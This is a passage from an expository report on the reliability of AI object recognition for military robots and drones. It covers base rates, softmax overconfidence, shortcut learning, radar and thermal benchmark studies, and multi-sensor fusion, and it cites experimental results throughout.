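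These results count pixels, whereas the worked example counts objects. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) argues that physical location is what matters to a deminer, and merges the marked pixels into seven mine sites before counting. Simonson's *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* points out that testers of mine detectors generally use a third measure, false alarms per unit of area or time. If the 10,000 objects of the example were spread over 4 square kilometres, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 25 false alarms per square kilometre. The same detector would produce about 2.5 per square kilometre on ground with a tenth as many objects.

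Checking an object repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames and each error is independent, a harmless object has a 26 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 30 frames. Errors on a motionless dog are not independent, so the true figure is probably between 1 and 26 per cent. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it is per frame or per object.

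### A label for every object

The detector in the example only separated threats from harmless objects. Classifiers usually have a longer list of labels, but developers fix the list before the robot goes anywhere. The network's last layer produces a raw score z for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the K scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

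Suppose the list is "person", "truck" and "bush", and the dog receives raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0 (invented numbers). The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which add up to 10.04. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.74 for "person", 0.16 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bush". These shares add up to 1, leaving nothing for the possibility that the object is something else, so the robot reports a person.

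Subtracting 10 from every raw score gives −8, −9.5 and −10, but the softmax result stays the same because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. An object that matches all three labels badly can therefore get the same 0.74 as one that matches "person" well. As *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains, softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the others, so a network given an unknown object assigns it the best-matching known label instead of rejecting it.

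The best match can also get a very high score. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) discusses "fooling" images, which look nothing like the labeled object but still get a high probability for its label. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022), plain softmax also gave relatively high scores to ordinary objects from outside the list, especially those similar in kind to objects on it. A dog may therefore be harder to recognize as unlisted when the list contains "wolf" than when it contains only vehicles.

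Adding labels helps only with objects that developers think of. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that the range of possible unknown objects is extremely large. An "other" label learned from fence posts and goats may not cover a child's pushchair. The alternative is unknown-object rejection, in which the classifier can return "none of these", for instance when its highest score is below a limit. Laboratory tests have to measure how well this works, but a score limit can't catch an unknown object that scores 0.99 for a known label.

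A score of 0.74 would be a true probability of being right if 74 per cent of all objects with that score were labelled correctly. The softmax formula does not ensure this. Doubling the dog's raw scores to 4, 1 and 0 raises the softmax score for "person" from 0.74 to 0.94, even though the labels stay in the same order and the image contains no more evidence.

Training encourages this inflation. If the image did show a person, the doubling would cut the logarithmic training error from 0.31 to 0.07. A network that already labels every training image correctly can therefore keep reducing its error just by making its raw scores larger. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) repeats a warning from 1990 that softmax scores are poor estimates of probability. Developers can rescale the scores to match the error rates on a set of labelled images, but the match may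 not hold for objects unlike those in the set.

### Cues that work only in the training data

A network's training carries over to new images only to the extent that they come from the same mixture of places, seasons, sensors and objects as the training images. A difference between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. The base rate can change, new kinds of object can appear, or a familiar truck can look different because it is covered in snow.

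In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why a network that did well in testing can fail when its inputs change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

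At least three rules would have solved the training task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would also have passed a test on pictures of the same type, so neither the training error nor the test score could show whether the network used the intended rule or one of the others. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on such a test but fails when conditions change. The usual error measure also makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works.

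A classifier takes a background shortcut when it relies on an object's surroundings instead of the object. Suppose 95 per cent of the trucks in a training set stand on dirt tracks, but only 5 per cent of the harmless objects do (invented figures). A track then counts as evidence for "truck" with a likelihood ratio, L, of 0.95/0.05, or 19. In a village where everything stands beside a track, the true L is 1, but the trained network still applies a value of about 19. If the shape and heat of a rubbish skip put the odds of "truck" at 1 to 10, the track would raise them to 19 to 10, a probability of about 66 per cent.

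The star and moon network was a toy example, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, long the standard type for images, would not have taken that shortcut because of its design. They also cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

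Surroundings can help identify an object, since trucks stand on tracks more often than in ponds. People use context too, but according to Geirhos and colleagues, their judgements suffer much less than a model's when it is missing. Larger training sets do not reliably fix this reliance on context. If every new image of a truck comes from the same test range, the track predicts the label as well as before. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise warns that shortcuts persist when the collected images share similar backgrounds.

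### Assumptions built into the data

The training set may not contain the harmless objects that the robot will meet. Developers of a vehicle detector have good reason to photograph trucks from every side, but less reason to photograph hay bales, skips and dead cows. Training corrects only the errors that occur on training images, so if none of them shows a hay bale, training won't correct the network for labelling one a truck.

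Developers also tend to over-represent threats in training data, because a network that saw a threat in only one of every thousand images would learn little about threats. Suppose half the training objects are threats, and the network gives an object a 0.95 probability of being one. If the network is well calibrated on the training set, the odds there are 19 to 1 that the object is a threat. Where only 1 object in 1,000 is a threat, the odds fall to 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

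Balancing the data this way can amount to moving the threshold. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* reports an experiment by Maloof in which duplicating examples of the rarer class gave almost the same results as adjusting the threshold. In the case above, raising an alarm at 0.5 would mean treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without anyone intending that ratio. But *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce.

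A third assumption is that images from one place can be used for both training and testing. When developers split a single recording at random, nearly identical frames of the same truck can end up in both the training and test sets. Lekhak and colleagues avoided this by training their neural network on one part of the scene and testing it on another. The network had the best average precision in the test area, 0.814, and they conclude that it generalises better than the older methods. But the test area held only two mines, in the same image as the five used for training, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform in another field, or in the same field in another season.

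Radar research has had a similar problem for decades. Zhou and colleagues report that recent methods score close to the maximum on MSTAR, a 1990s set of about 14,600 radar images of vehicles. Yet models trained under its standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle or the vehicle's configuration changes. One reason they give is that a model may rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset.

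The theory explains why these errors occur and in which direction each assumption shifts them, but not how large they are in a real system. The 95 and 1 per cent in the worked example are invented, and the true base rate on a given street may be unknown and change by the hour. The softmax formula also doesn't show how heavily a particular network relies on dirt tracks. Axelsson had the same reservation about his own calculation, calling its probabilities subjective until someone measured them.

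Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, goes further and argues that autonomous military systems will have failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The theory implies that some failures are very likely, but it can't be used to predict how many. The same equations apply to a detector that flags 1 harmless object in 100 and one that flags 1 in 100,000, so only measurements can show which one a robot has.

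## Laboratory tests of what recognition models rely on

To test why a classifier labels a picture "dog", a researcher can erase the dog and run the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it must come from something else in the picture, such as a bush. Experiments like this change one thing and hold the rest constant, which is hardly possible on a village street.

### Radar images with the vehicle erased

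*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests what a recognition model relies on in radar images. The first test used MSTAR, a benchmark from the 1990s. In the version used, each image is 128 pixels square and has one of ten types of military vehicle at its centre. Shaya took ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs, trained it on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and tested it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. It identified 99.1 per cent of the vehicles correctly, averaged over three training runs.

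Shaya then blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every image, leaving a 16-pixel border of ground. A network trained and tested on these borders identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Blacking out only the central 64 × 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 per cent, so the clues weren't confined to the ground right beside the vehicle. Even a simple network with no previous training reached 39.9 per cent using a border only 8 pixels wide.

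Radar researchers have known about this problem for over 20 years. In papers from 2004 and 2005 cited by Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues found that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that MSTAR's training and test images shared. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions, but it remained the main benchmark. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

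Shaya's network trained on the borders scored 73.3 per cent, so the ground contains enough information to name most of the vehicles. But the network that scored 99.1 per cent was trained separately and may not have used that information. A network that saw only the central 64 × 64 pixels scored 98.5 per cent, so the vehicle was also nearly enough by itself. To find out whether a network relies on the vehicle or the ground, researchers have to alter the images after training. Belloni and colleagues (2021), also cited by Shaya, removed the ground from the images given to a trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as low as when they masked the vehicle instead (27 per cent). Some of that fall may have occurred because the classifier had never seen a vehicle on a blank background. But Geng and colleagues made a less drastic change, swapping in different clutter, and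 accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

### The same test on newer data

ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set, was designed to avoid MSTAR's limitation to a single grass field. It has about 97,000 images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of place. On its standard test, Shaya's network scored 90.8 per cent with the whole image and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle erased, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. A network that received only the outline of the erased square scored 5.2 per cent, so the square's position revealed very little about the vehicle model.

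The standard test probably makes the background more useful for recognition than it should be. It divides the images at random, so near-copies showing almost the same patch of ground can appear in both the training and test sets.

ATRNet-STAR also has a harder test, in which the network trains on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then is tested on recognising them at a factory, in a town and in woodland. The table gives the share of vehicles named correctly. The figures for the training scenes come from images that Shaya held back from training.

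| What the network saw | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, erasing the ground raised accuracy by 8 points, so the surroundings had been causing errors. The network may have learned to associate certain vehicles with certain ground, or nearby walls and trees may have interfered with recognition. The ground-only network's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 6.9 per cent, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

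Either way, the ground accounts for only a small part of the loss. The vehicle-only network lost 64 points in the new scenes, compared with 74 for the network given the full images. One reason may be that about two-thirds of each "vehicle-only" image was still ground, because Shaya kept a square of 80 × 80 pixels and the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 × 45. Another may be that the training data was narrow, with 29 of the 40 vehicle models appearing in just one of the two training scenes.

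Shaya tested whether a network trained first on radar images would do better than one trained first on photographs. The radar network was SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a network that learns from a broad collection of data before developers adapt it to a particular task. It had learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle erased, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. SARATR-X had evidently become better at using the ground around a vehicle to identify it. In the new scenes it scored only 16.8 per cent, or 26.1 per cent when shown the vehicle alone.

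Shaya suggests that filling in radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test the idea. The ranking of the two networks in new scenes is also uncertain. In the benchmark's own published results, SARATR-X is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt, by 19.5 to 16.5 per cent. Neither network copes with the change of scene in either set of results.

### Missing angles in the training library

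Radar images also change with the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. A steeper view shortens the shadows and exposes different surfaces to the radar. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from one, two or three of the dataset's four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested them on the others. Every network was trained on 230 images of each vehicle model, regardless of the number of angles, so the amount of data could not explain differences between networks.

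Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle.

Results varied widely around these averages, from 37 to 73 per cent at a gap of 15 degrees. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45, but one trained at 45 scored only 42 per cent at 60, perhaps because shadows and reflections change fastest in steep views. Training on more angles didn't help on average, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. In the test at 45 degrees, replacing half the 30-degree training images with 15-degree ones cut accuracy from 71 to 64 per cent. The result might be different with more data at every angle.

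In practice, a military recognition system's library of known vehicles has gaps. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle models at two angles and of the other ten at only one, then testing it at the angle that the ten lacked. Shaya ran the experiment four times with a different group of ten each time, so that every model lacked that angle once.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Accuracy when all 40 models lack the test angle | Accuracy on the ten when only they lack it | Images of the ten labelled as one of the other 30 |
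|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (30° to 45°) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° (15° to 45°) | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° (15° to 60°) | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

A fuller image library made the network worse at recognising vehicles that the library did not show from the test angle. Shaya attributes this to the network using the viewing angle as a clue. If all the training images from 60 degrees show one of 30 vehicles, the network learns that anything seen from 60 degrees is probably one of those 30. It scored 69 to 86 per cent on those 30 at the test angle, so anyone who checked only them would think the network worked well at that angle.

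This is a form of the fixed label list problem in which the right label is on the list, but the network has learned to rule it out at that angle. Shaya describes the resulting errors as confident, but the experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, so it can't show whether requiring a minimum score would have caught them. Because the aircraft's angle is known, the software could instead send an image to a human analyst when the nearest angle in the library is too far away, though this is only a suggestion so far.

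Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and Shaya trained each network with only one recipe. The newer data set contains no military vehicles, and Shaya limited the training data from it to 800 images per model. ConvNeXt scored 90.8 per cent under that limit, compared with the 96.0 per cent that the set's creators got using all of the data. Still, the MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work, and the 22.8 per cent score in new scenes is within the 12.9 to 33.6 per cent range of other networks on the same test. The evidence for the partial-library effect is weaker because it comes from only three pairs of angles.

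### Partly hidden vehicles

Another difficulty is that in ordinary photographs something often stands in front of the vehicle. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this problem at the Dutch research organisation TNO. CLIP is a family of models that learn from captioned internet pictures and can then choose between written labels without training on examples of each. The researchers collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle and set aside roughly 30 of each for testing. They then covered 0 to 100 per cent of each picture with grey, in steps of 5 per cent, using large blocks, vertical bars, or tiny specks and streaks that imitated snow and rain.

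Small obstructions such as rain streaks reduced accuracy much more than bars did. One of the larger models correctly identified 81 per cent of the vehicles in clear pictures. When about 80 per cent of the picture was covered, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with bars and by 60 with rain. A bar may leave a whole wheel or turret visible, whereas streaks break up every part of the vehicle.

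The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the label. In the example they show, rain over 20 per cent of the picture moved some of that influence from the vehicle to the background, and rain over 70 per cent moved most of it. This suggests that a classifier may rely on the surroundings when it can't detect the object clearly. However, such maps are only a rough guide, and this result comes from a single example.

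Bigger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy when the vehicles were covered. Averaged over all types and amounts of cover, the smallest model of the newest family kept 56 per cent of its clear-picture accuracy and the largest kept 77 per cent. Retraining only the last layer of one model on the vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but the share that it kept under snow fell from 54 to 36 per cent. van Woerden and colleagues call this a loss of robustness. The retrained model was still slightly more accurate under snow, averaging about 32 per cent (0.88 × 0.36) against 30 per cent (0.556 × 0.54) before retraining.

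How far these results apply to a vehicle in the woods depends on the vegetation in front of it. Van Woerden and colleagues used bars and a grid of missing squares to represent vegetation, and the models still performed fairly well with both, but fine twigs may affect them more like the streaks did. They ran each test once, on a small private collection of images. Every image showed one of the 18 vehicles, so the experiment measured how often a model confuses a T-72 with a T-90, but not how often it mistakes a tractor for either tank.

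### Thermal images from new distances and places

*YOLOatr* reports 99.6 per cent accuracy on thermal images taken at the same distances as the network's training images. The images come from a US military database of videos showing vehicles driving in a circle in the desert, 1 to 5 kilometres from the camera. The database appears to hold a single one-minute video for each combination of vehicle, distance and time of day, so the training and test images at any one distance must have come from the same videos. A vehicle moved only about 15 centimetres between frames. If the developers divided the frames at random, nearly every test image had a near-copy in the training set.

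In a stricter test, the *YOLOatr* network was trained at ranges of 1 to 2.5 kilometres and tested at 3. Its average precision across the four vehicle types fell from 99.6 to 37.7 per cent. The standard YOLOv5 network it is based on fell from 99.4 to about 27 per cent. At 3 kilometres, only 28 per cent of the objects that *YOLOatr* labelled as pickup trucks were pickup trucks.

The developers offer several possible reasons, including the vehicle's smaller image and the different clutter behind it. Size alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because a vehicle looks only a sixth narrower at 3 kilometres than at 2.5, and the network had already learned to handle vehicles whose apparent width varied by a factor of 2.5. The change of background may have mattered more, but the test didn't separate the two effects.

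Earlier research had found similar failures. In a 2021 study by Cuellar and Mahalanobis that *YOLOatr* cites, an older detector trained at 4 to 4.5 kilometres scored 96 per cent at those distances and less than 4 per cent at 5 kilometres. A network that used movement across several frames scored 95 per cent at 5 kilometres, which is encouraging, but only for moving vehicles.

Infrared detectors also perform worse in new places. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, retrained 14 published detectors under identical settings on each of three collections of infrared images, then tested them on all three. They measured false alarms as the number of pixels per million wrongly marked as separate targets. When trained on the NUDT collection, the detector SCTransNet wrongly marked 3.9 pixels per million on new images from NUDT and 89.5 on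 images from another collection, IRSTD1k. All 14 detectors trained on NUDT had higher false-alarm rates on IRSTD1k than on NUDT, by factors of about 2.6 to 23.

SCTransNet had the largest increase, from 3.9 to 89.5 marked pixels per million, a factor of 23. Part of the increase occurred because the IRSTD1k images are harder. Even when SCTransNet trained on IRSTD1k itself, it marked 16.8 pixels per million there. The harder images therefore account for a factor of about 4.3 (from 3.9 to 16.8), and training on different data accounts for a factor of about 5.3 (from 16.8 to 89.5).

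Detectors trained on complex scenes can work well on simpler ones. Most of the detectors trained on the IRSTD1k image collection did better on another collection, SIRST, than on new images from IRSTD1k, and a few even beat detectors trained on SIRST. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the scenes, since SIRST shows mainly sky, while IRSTD1k adds woods and buildings. A detector that has learned to ignore trees has little trouble with clouds, but one that has learned to ignore only clouds has trouble with trees. This is a problem for a ground robot whose software was trained on simple backgrounds. Mistaking background features for targets was also the main cause of errors in locating targets.

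### Whether larger models close the gap

Most of these tests used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, are far larger and were trained on a much wider range of images. Those images are mostly colour photographs, so testing the models on thermal pictures is a fair way to find out whether their size and varied training can make up for a lack of thermal training data.

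*ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with about 55,000 questions on thermal images of streets, offices and parks. Most could tell a thermal image from a colour one, but they did much worse at comparing temperatures, such as deciding which of two people had the warmer forehead. Guessing would get half of these comparisons right. The freely available models got 37 to 61 per cent, except for one that failed completely, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 74 per cent and people got 84. Two models sometimes answered 37 °C, normal body temperature, seemingly regardless of the image.

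Model size helped little. A model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 54 per cent on the temperature comparisons, less than one with 11 billion. Training on thermal images helped more. After Shrivastava and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, its average error in counting people on city roads fell from 3.55 to 1.85, close to the human figure of 1.73. Its score on the temperature comparisons rose from 44 to 58 per cent, still far below the human score.

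Large models have done better on other tests. *IF-Bench* (2025) has 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. Larger models consistently scored higher on it, though they still struggled with fine detail. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), four general-purpose models answered 78 to 86 per cent of questions correctly from thermal images alone and 76 to 90 per cent from colour images. Two of the four did slightly better with the thermal images.

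The disagreement may arise because many questions about a thermal image can be answered from outlines and layout, without understanding heat. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, found signs of this when they gave the *IF-Bench* questions to 11 models and had them explain their answers. On average, 36.9 per cent of the correct answers came with an explanation that did not cite adequate evidence in the infrared image. The figure ranged from 4 to 18 per cent for the strongest models and from 47 to 88 per cent for the weakest. When the researchers replaced the infrared image with an artificial colour version, the models gave about as many correct answers as before, but their explanations cited heat less.

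This evidence is weaker than a test using a picture with the vehicle erased, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers, and both were among the 11 models tested. Their grades agreed well with human judgements, but only 48 answers were compared.

Scale seems to help with partly hidden vehicles and with general questions about a scene. It has helped less with judging heat, and SARATR-X still had trouble when the scene changed, despite pre-training on a large radar collection. Training on the right kind of image looks more useful than size alone. It remains unclear how the largest models would do on a drone's view of a village, since Shrivastava and colleagues used everyday scenes of people and traffic, many at close range.

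### From the laboratory to the field

No opponent tried to deceive the software in these experiments. *YOLOatr* notes that vehicles in war hide on purpose, and Zhou and colleagues list deliberate interference among the conditions that radar recognition must withstand. Opponents use camouflage to cause misses and decoys to cause false alarms. These tactics make average accuracy a poor guide, because the average includes easy cases and an opponent will look for hard ones. Even software that has learned exactly what its developers intended can mistake a decoy for a real target if the decoy has the shape and heat that the software relies on.

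The experiments identify causes most clearly when only one thing differs between two conditions. In the change of scene, Shaya's networks had the same training images, settings and test vehicles, with and without the surrounding ground, so the 8-point gain must come from removing the ground. Comparisons between infrared collections are harder to interpret because the collections can differ in their cameras, scenes and labelling all at once. Pang and colleagues can show that detectors transfer badly between collections, but not which difference is responsible.

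A cause found this way probably operates outside the laboratory too, but the size of its effect there depends on how often the conditions occur. Let s be the share of a robot's images that come from scenes like those in its training data. With the two whole-image scores from the change of scene, overall accuracy would be

accuracy = s × 96.8% + (1 − s) × 22.8%

This is 89 per cent if s is 0.9, 60 per cent if s is 0.5 and 30 per cent if s is 0.1. Laboratory tests measure the two scores but not s, which depends on where the robot goes. The scores would also change in another town or with another sensor.

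Error rates also depend on the task. Shaya's network had to choose between 40 vehicle models, and many of its errors may have been between similar cars. A robot that only needs to tell trucks from cars would make fewer mistakes. But it would also encounter objects that aren't vehicles, whereas every image in both radar benchmarks contains a vehicle. A network could therefore score 99.1 per cent on MSTAR and still label every bush as one of ten military vehicles. The benchmarks don't measure false alarms on harmless objects, which largely determine precision when threats are rare.

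## Laboratory tests of remedies: more sensors, better training data and an "unknown" answer

In the earlier example of 10,000 objects and 10 threats, a robot whose sensor caught 95 per cent of threats and flagged 1 per cent of harmless objects had a precision of about 9 per cent. An obvious remedy is sensor fusion, which combines data from two or more sensors into one judgement. Suppose the robot gets a second sensor with the same error rates and raises an alarm only when both flag an object.

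If the sensors err independently, the chance that both flag a given harmless object is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which leaves about 1 false alarm. The chance that both flag a given threat is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the robot finds about 9 of the 10 threats and its precision rises to 90 per cent.

Real sensors may share some of their errors. A hay bale warmed by the sun can resemble a vehicle in both a colour picture and a thermal one. If the second sensor repeats 20 per cent of the first one's false alarms, about 20 of them remain and precision is only 31 per cent.

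| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 90% |
| 5% | 5 | 64% |
| 20% | 20 | 31% |
| 60% | 60 | 13% |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far separately trained networks make the same mistakes on small pictures of characters and everyday objects. Even networks with different designs, starting weights and training data made errors that correlated at close to 0.60. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that correlation would put them in the last row of the table. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. The 0.60 figure is probably too pessimistic for two different sensors, because these networks were all given the same picture.

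Different sensors can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before fusion, and combinations of bad weather and worn parts whose effects resemble ordinary clutter. The fusion software may then report objects that aren't there.

A designer more worried about missed threats could have the robot raise an alarm when either sensor flags the object. If the sensors' errors were independent, the robot would then find 99.75 per cent of threats but raise about 199 false alarms, and its precision would fall below 5 per cent. Adding a sensor can therefore increase or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for combining the sensors' results.

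### Combining pixels, features or decisions

Software can combine data from two sensors at three stages. Early fusion stacks the raw images, so one network receives, say, red, green and heat values for every pixel. Feature-level fusion gives each sensor its own first layers and merges the patterns they extract. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the detections.

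De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026), in *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, compared early and late fusion on images of a small drone. Their early method replaced the blue channel of a colour picture with the thermal image. It reached an average precision of 75.7 per cent, against 72 per cent for late fusion, and needed about half the computing. For both figures, a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The data set held only 400 image pairs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

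Their late method merged two boxes whose centres were within 50 pixels of each other, and kept any box that only one detector had found. This is the "either" rule from the worked example. It helps when one camera misses the drone, but it can't remove a false alarm that only one camera produced.

Fusion didn't always beat the better camera. In a separate test on 100 images, De Zan and colleagues tried four published ways of blending the pictures. All four had lower average precision (84.6 to 96.8 per cent) than the colour camera alone (97.0 per cent), but three did better than it on a stricter measure that requires more accurate boxes.

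*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) explains that when a sensor fails, its corrupted data spoils the combined features, and developers often have to retrain the whole network to cope. Late fusion keeps the sensors separate, but loses fine detail that shows up only when software compares the raw signals.

*Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) measured how large this effect can be. CFT, a detector that merges features from colour and thermal images, had an average precision of 78.7 per cent with both images, but only 35.0 per cent when one was missing from every pair. A detector designed for missing sensors still scored 76.0 per cent with one image missing. The remaining image must therefore have contained nearly all the information needed, but CFT had not learned to use it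 alone.

*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026), which tested a camera combined with sonar, also found that training matters. When the camera images were at their worst, a fixed combination of the two sensors scored 0.434, lower than the camera software alone (0.461). With the next-worst images, software that adjusted the weight of each sensor scored 0.501 if it had trained only on clear images and 0.644 if it had also trained on degraded ones.

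Milder faults can do little harm. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) blurred one of two cameras in a fused drone detector. Three of the detector's four scores fell by 1.2 points or less, and the fourth fell from 88.0 to 82.7 at worst. Blur may do less harm than a missing image because the drone can still be visible as a blob.

Sometimes the lost sensor supplied information that the other lacks. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports an average precision of 0.674 with both camera and lidar, but the most robust method in its comparison reached only 0.35 with the camera alone. Part of that loss is probably unavoidable, since a single camera image doesn't directly measure distance.

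### Telling birds from drones

Most of these experiments test whether software can find an object. *AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, October 2026) is closer to the problem of the dog and the bush, because it includes both a target, drones, and a harmless look-alike, birds. The data set contains 32,040 pairs of colour and infrared frames from 115 surveillance videos. About two-thirds of the objects are only 8 to 16 pixels across.

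They did not train a detector. They cut out each labelled bird and drone, reduced the cut-out to eight numbers per camera, and fitted one multidimensional bell curve to the birds and another to the drones. Less overlap between the curves makes the two easier to separate. If birds and drones are equally common, the chance that the best possible rule confuses them is at most

½ · e^(−D)

where D measures the distance between the curves. The limit is 0.5, no better than guessing, if the curves coincide. For objects of 12 to 16 pixels, it was 0.148 with the colour camera, 0.198 with the infrared camera and 0.046 with both.

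Much of that apparent gain may come from the method, because the combined description had 16 numbers, twice as many as either camera's. With four numbers from each camera, the limit was 0.140, barely below the 0.148 for colour alone. Repeating the eight colour numbers lowered the limit to 0.127, although the copies contain no new information. Raghavan and colleagues report these checks and caution against using the gap to measure what the second camera contributes.

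They also simulated seven kinds of image damage at five strengths. The strongest speckle noise raised the limit from 0.148 to 0.375 for colour but only from 0.162 to 0.222 for infrared. Blur affected the two about equally. In simulation, then, a second camera is a useful backup against some faults but much less useful against others. These numbers are not a detector's error rates, because they apply only after the object has been located, and locating it is often the harder step for a robot.

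### Shifted and conflicting images

Two cameras mounted side by side don't put an object in the same place in their images. Raghavan and colleagues estimated the shift in a sample of *AVID* frames, and in 16.3 per cent of them it was larger than the typical bird or drone in the frame. In those frames, software that combines the two images pixel by pixel would combine the drone's colour with the heat reading from a patch of sky.

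In *LER-YOLO*, Hou, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a drone detector that estimates the shift between the colour and infrared images, realigns their features and gives less weight to places where the match looks unreliable. Its average precision was 89.7 per cent, compared with 80.7 for the colour camera alone and 81.2 for the infrared camera alone. Stacking the two cameras' data without these steps gave 86.7, so most of the gain came from adding a second camera.

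They then shifted the colour images on purpose. A shift of 5 pixels eliminated the method's advantage in average precision over a simpler version without the reliability weighting. At 40 pixels both versions scored 85.8 per cent, still better than either camera alone. Moderate misalignment seems to reduce accuracy less than losing a sensor does, although an artificial shift is simpler than the distortions caused by a vibrating vehicle.

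Sensors can also give conflicting results. A colour camera may indicate a threat while a thermal camera indicates a harmless object, and plain averaging can hide the conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a rule that turns such conflict into uncertainty. For each sensor, the method divides a total of 1 among "drone", "background" and "uncertain".

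Suppose the colour camera's output for the dog is 0.8 for "threat", 0.1 for "harmless" and 0.1 for "uncertain", and the thermal camera's output has the first two values reversed (these numbers are invented). Averaging the outputs leaves the uncertainty at 0.1. The new rule first computes the conflict between the cameras, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65. In its simplest form, it then reduces the beliefs in "threat" and "harmless" to 35 per cent of their former values, which raises the uncertainty to about 0.69. The robot could then withhold the alarm or ask an operator.

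In the test, combining the cameras raised accuracy to 0.670, from 0.604 for infrared alone and 0.598 for colour alone. But the conflict rule did no better than plain averaging, because the test videos contained almost no conflicts. A drone was visible in about 94 per cent of colour frames and 99 per cent of infrared ones. Also, when a camera detected nothing, the software raised the uncertainty but did not count the result as evidence against a drone. The experiment therefore does not show how well the rule would work on a street full of harmless objects.

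Hou and colleagues took their images from the same collection of videos. Their 4,294 test images contain 4,127 drones. Because nearly every image contains a target, their detector's precision of 96.9 per cent has the same weakness as precision measured on a mine-clearance test track.

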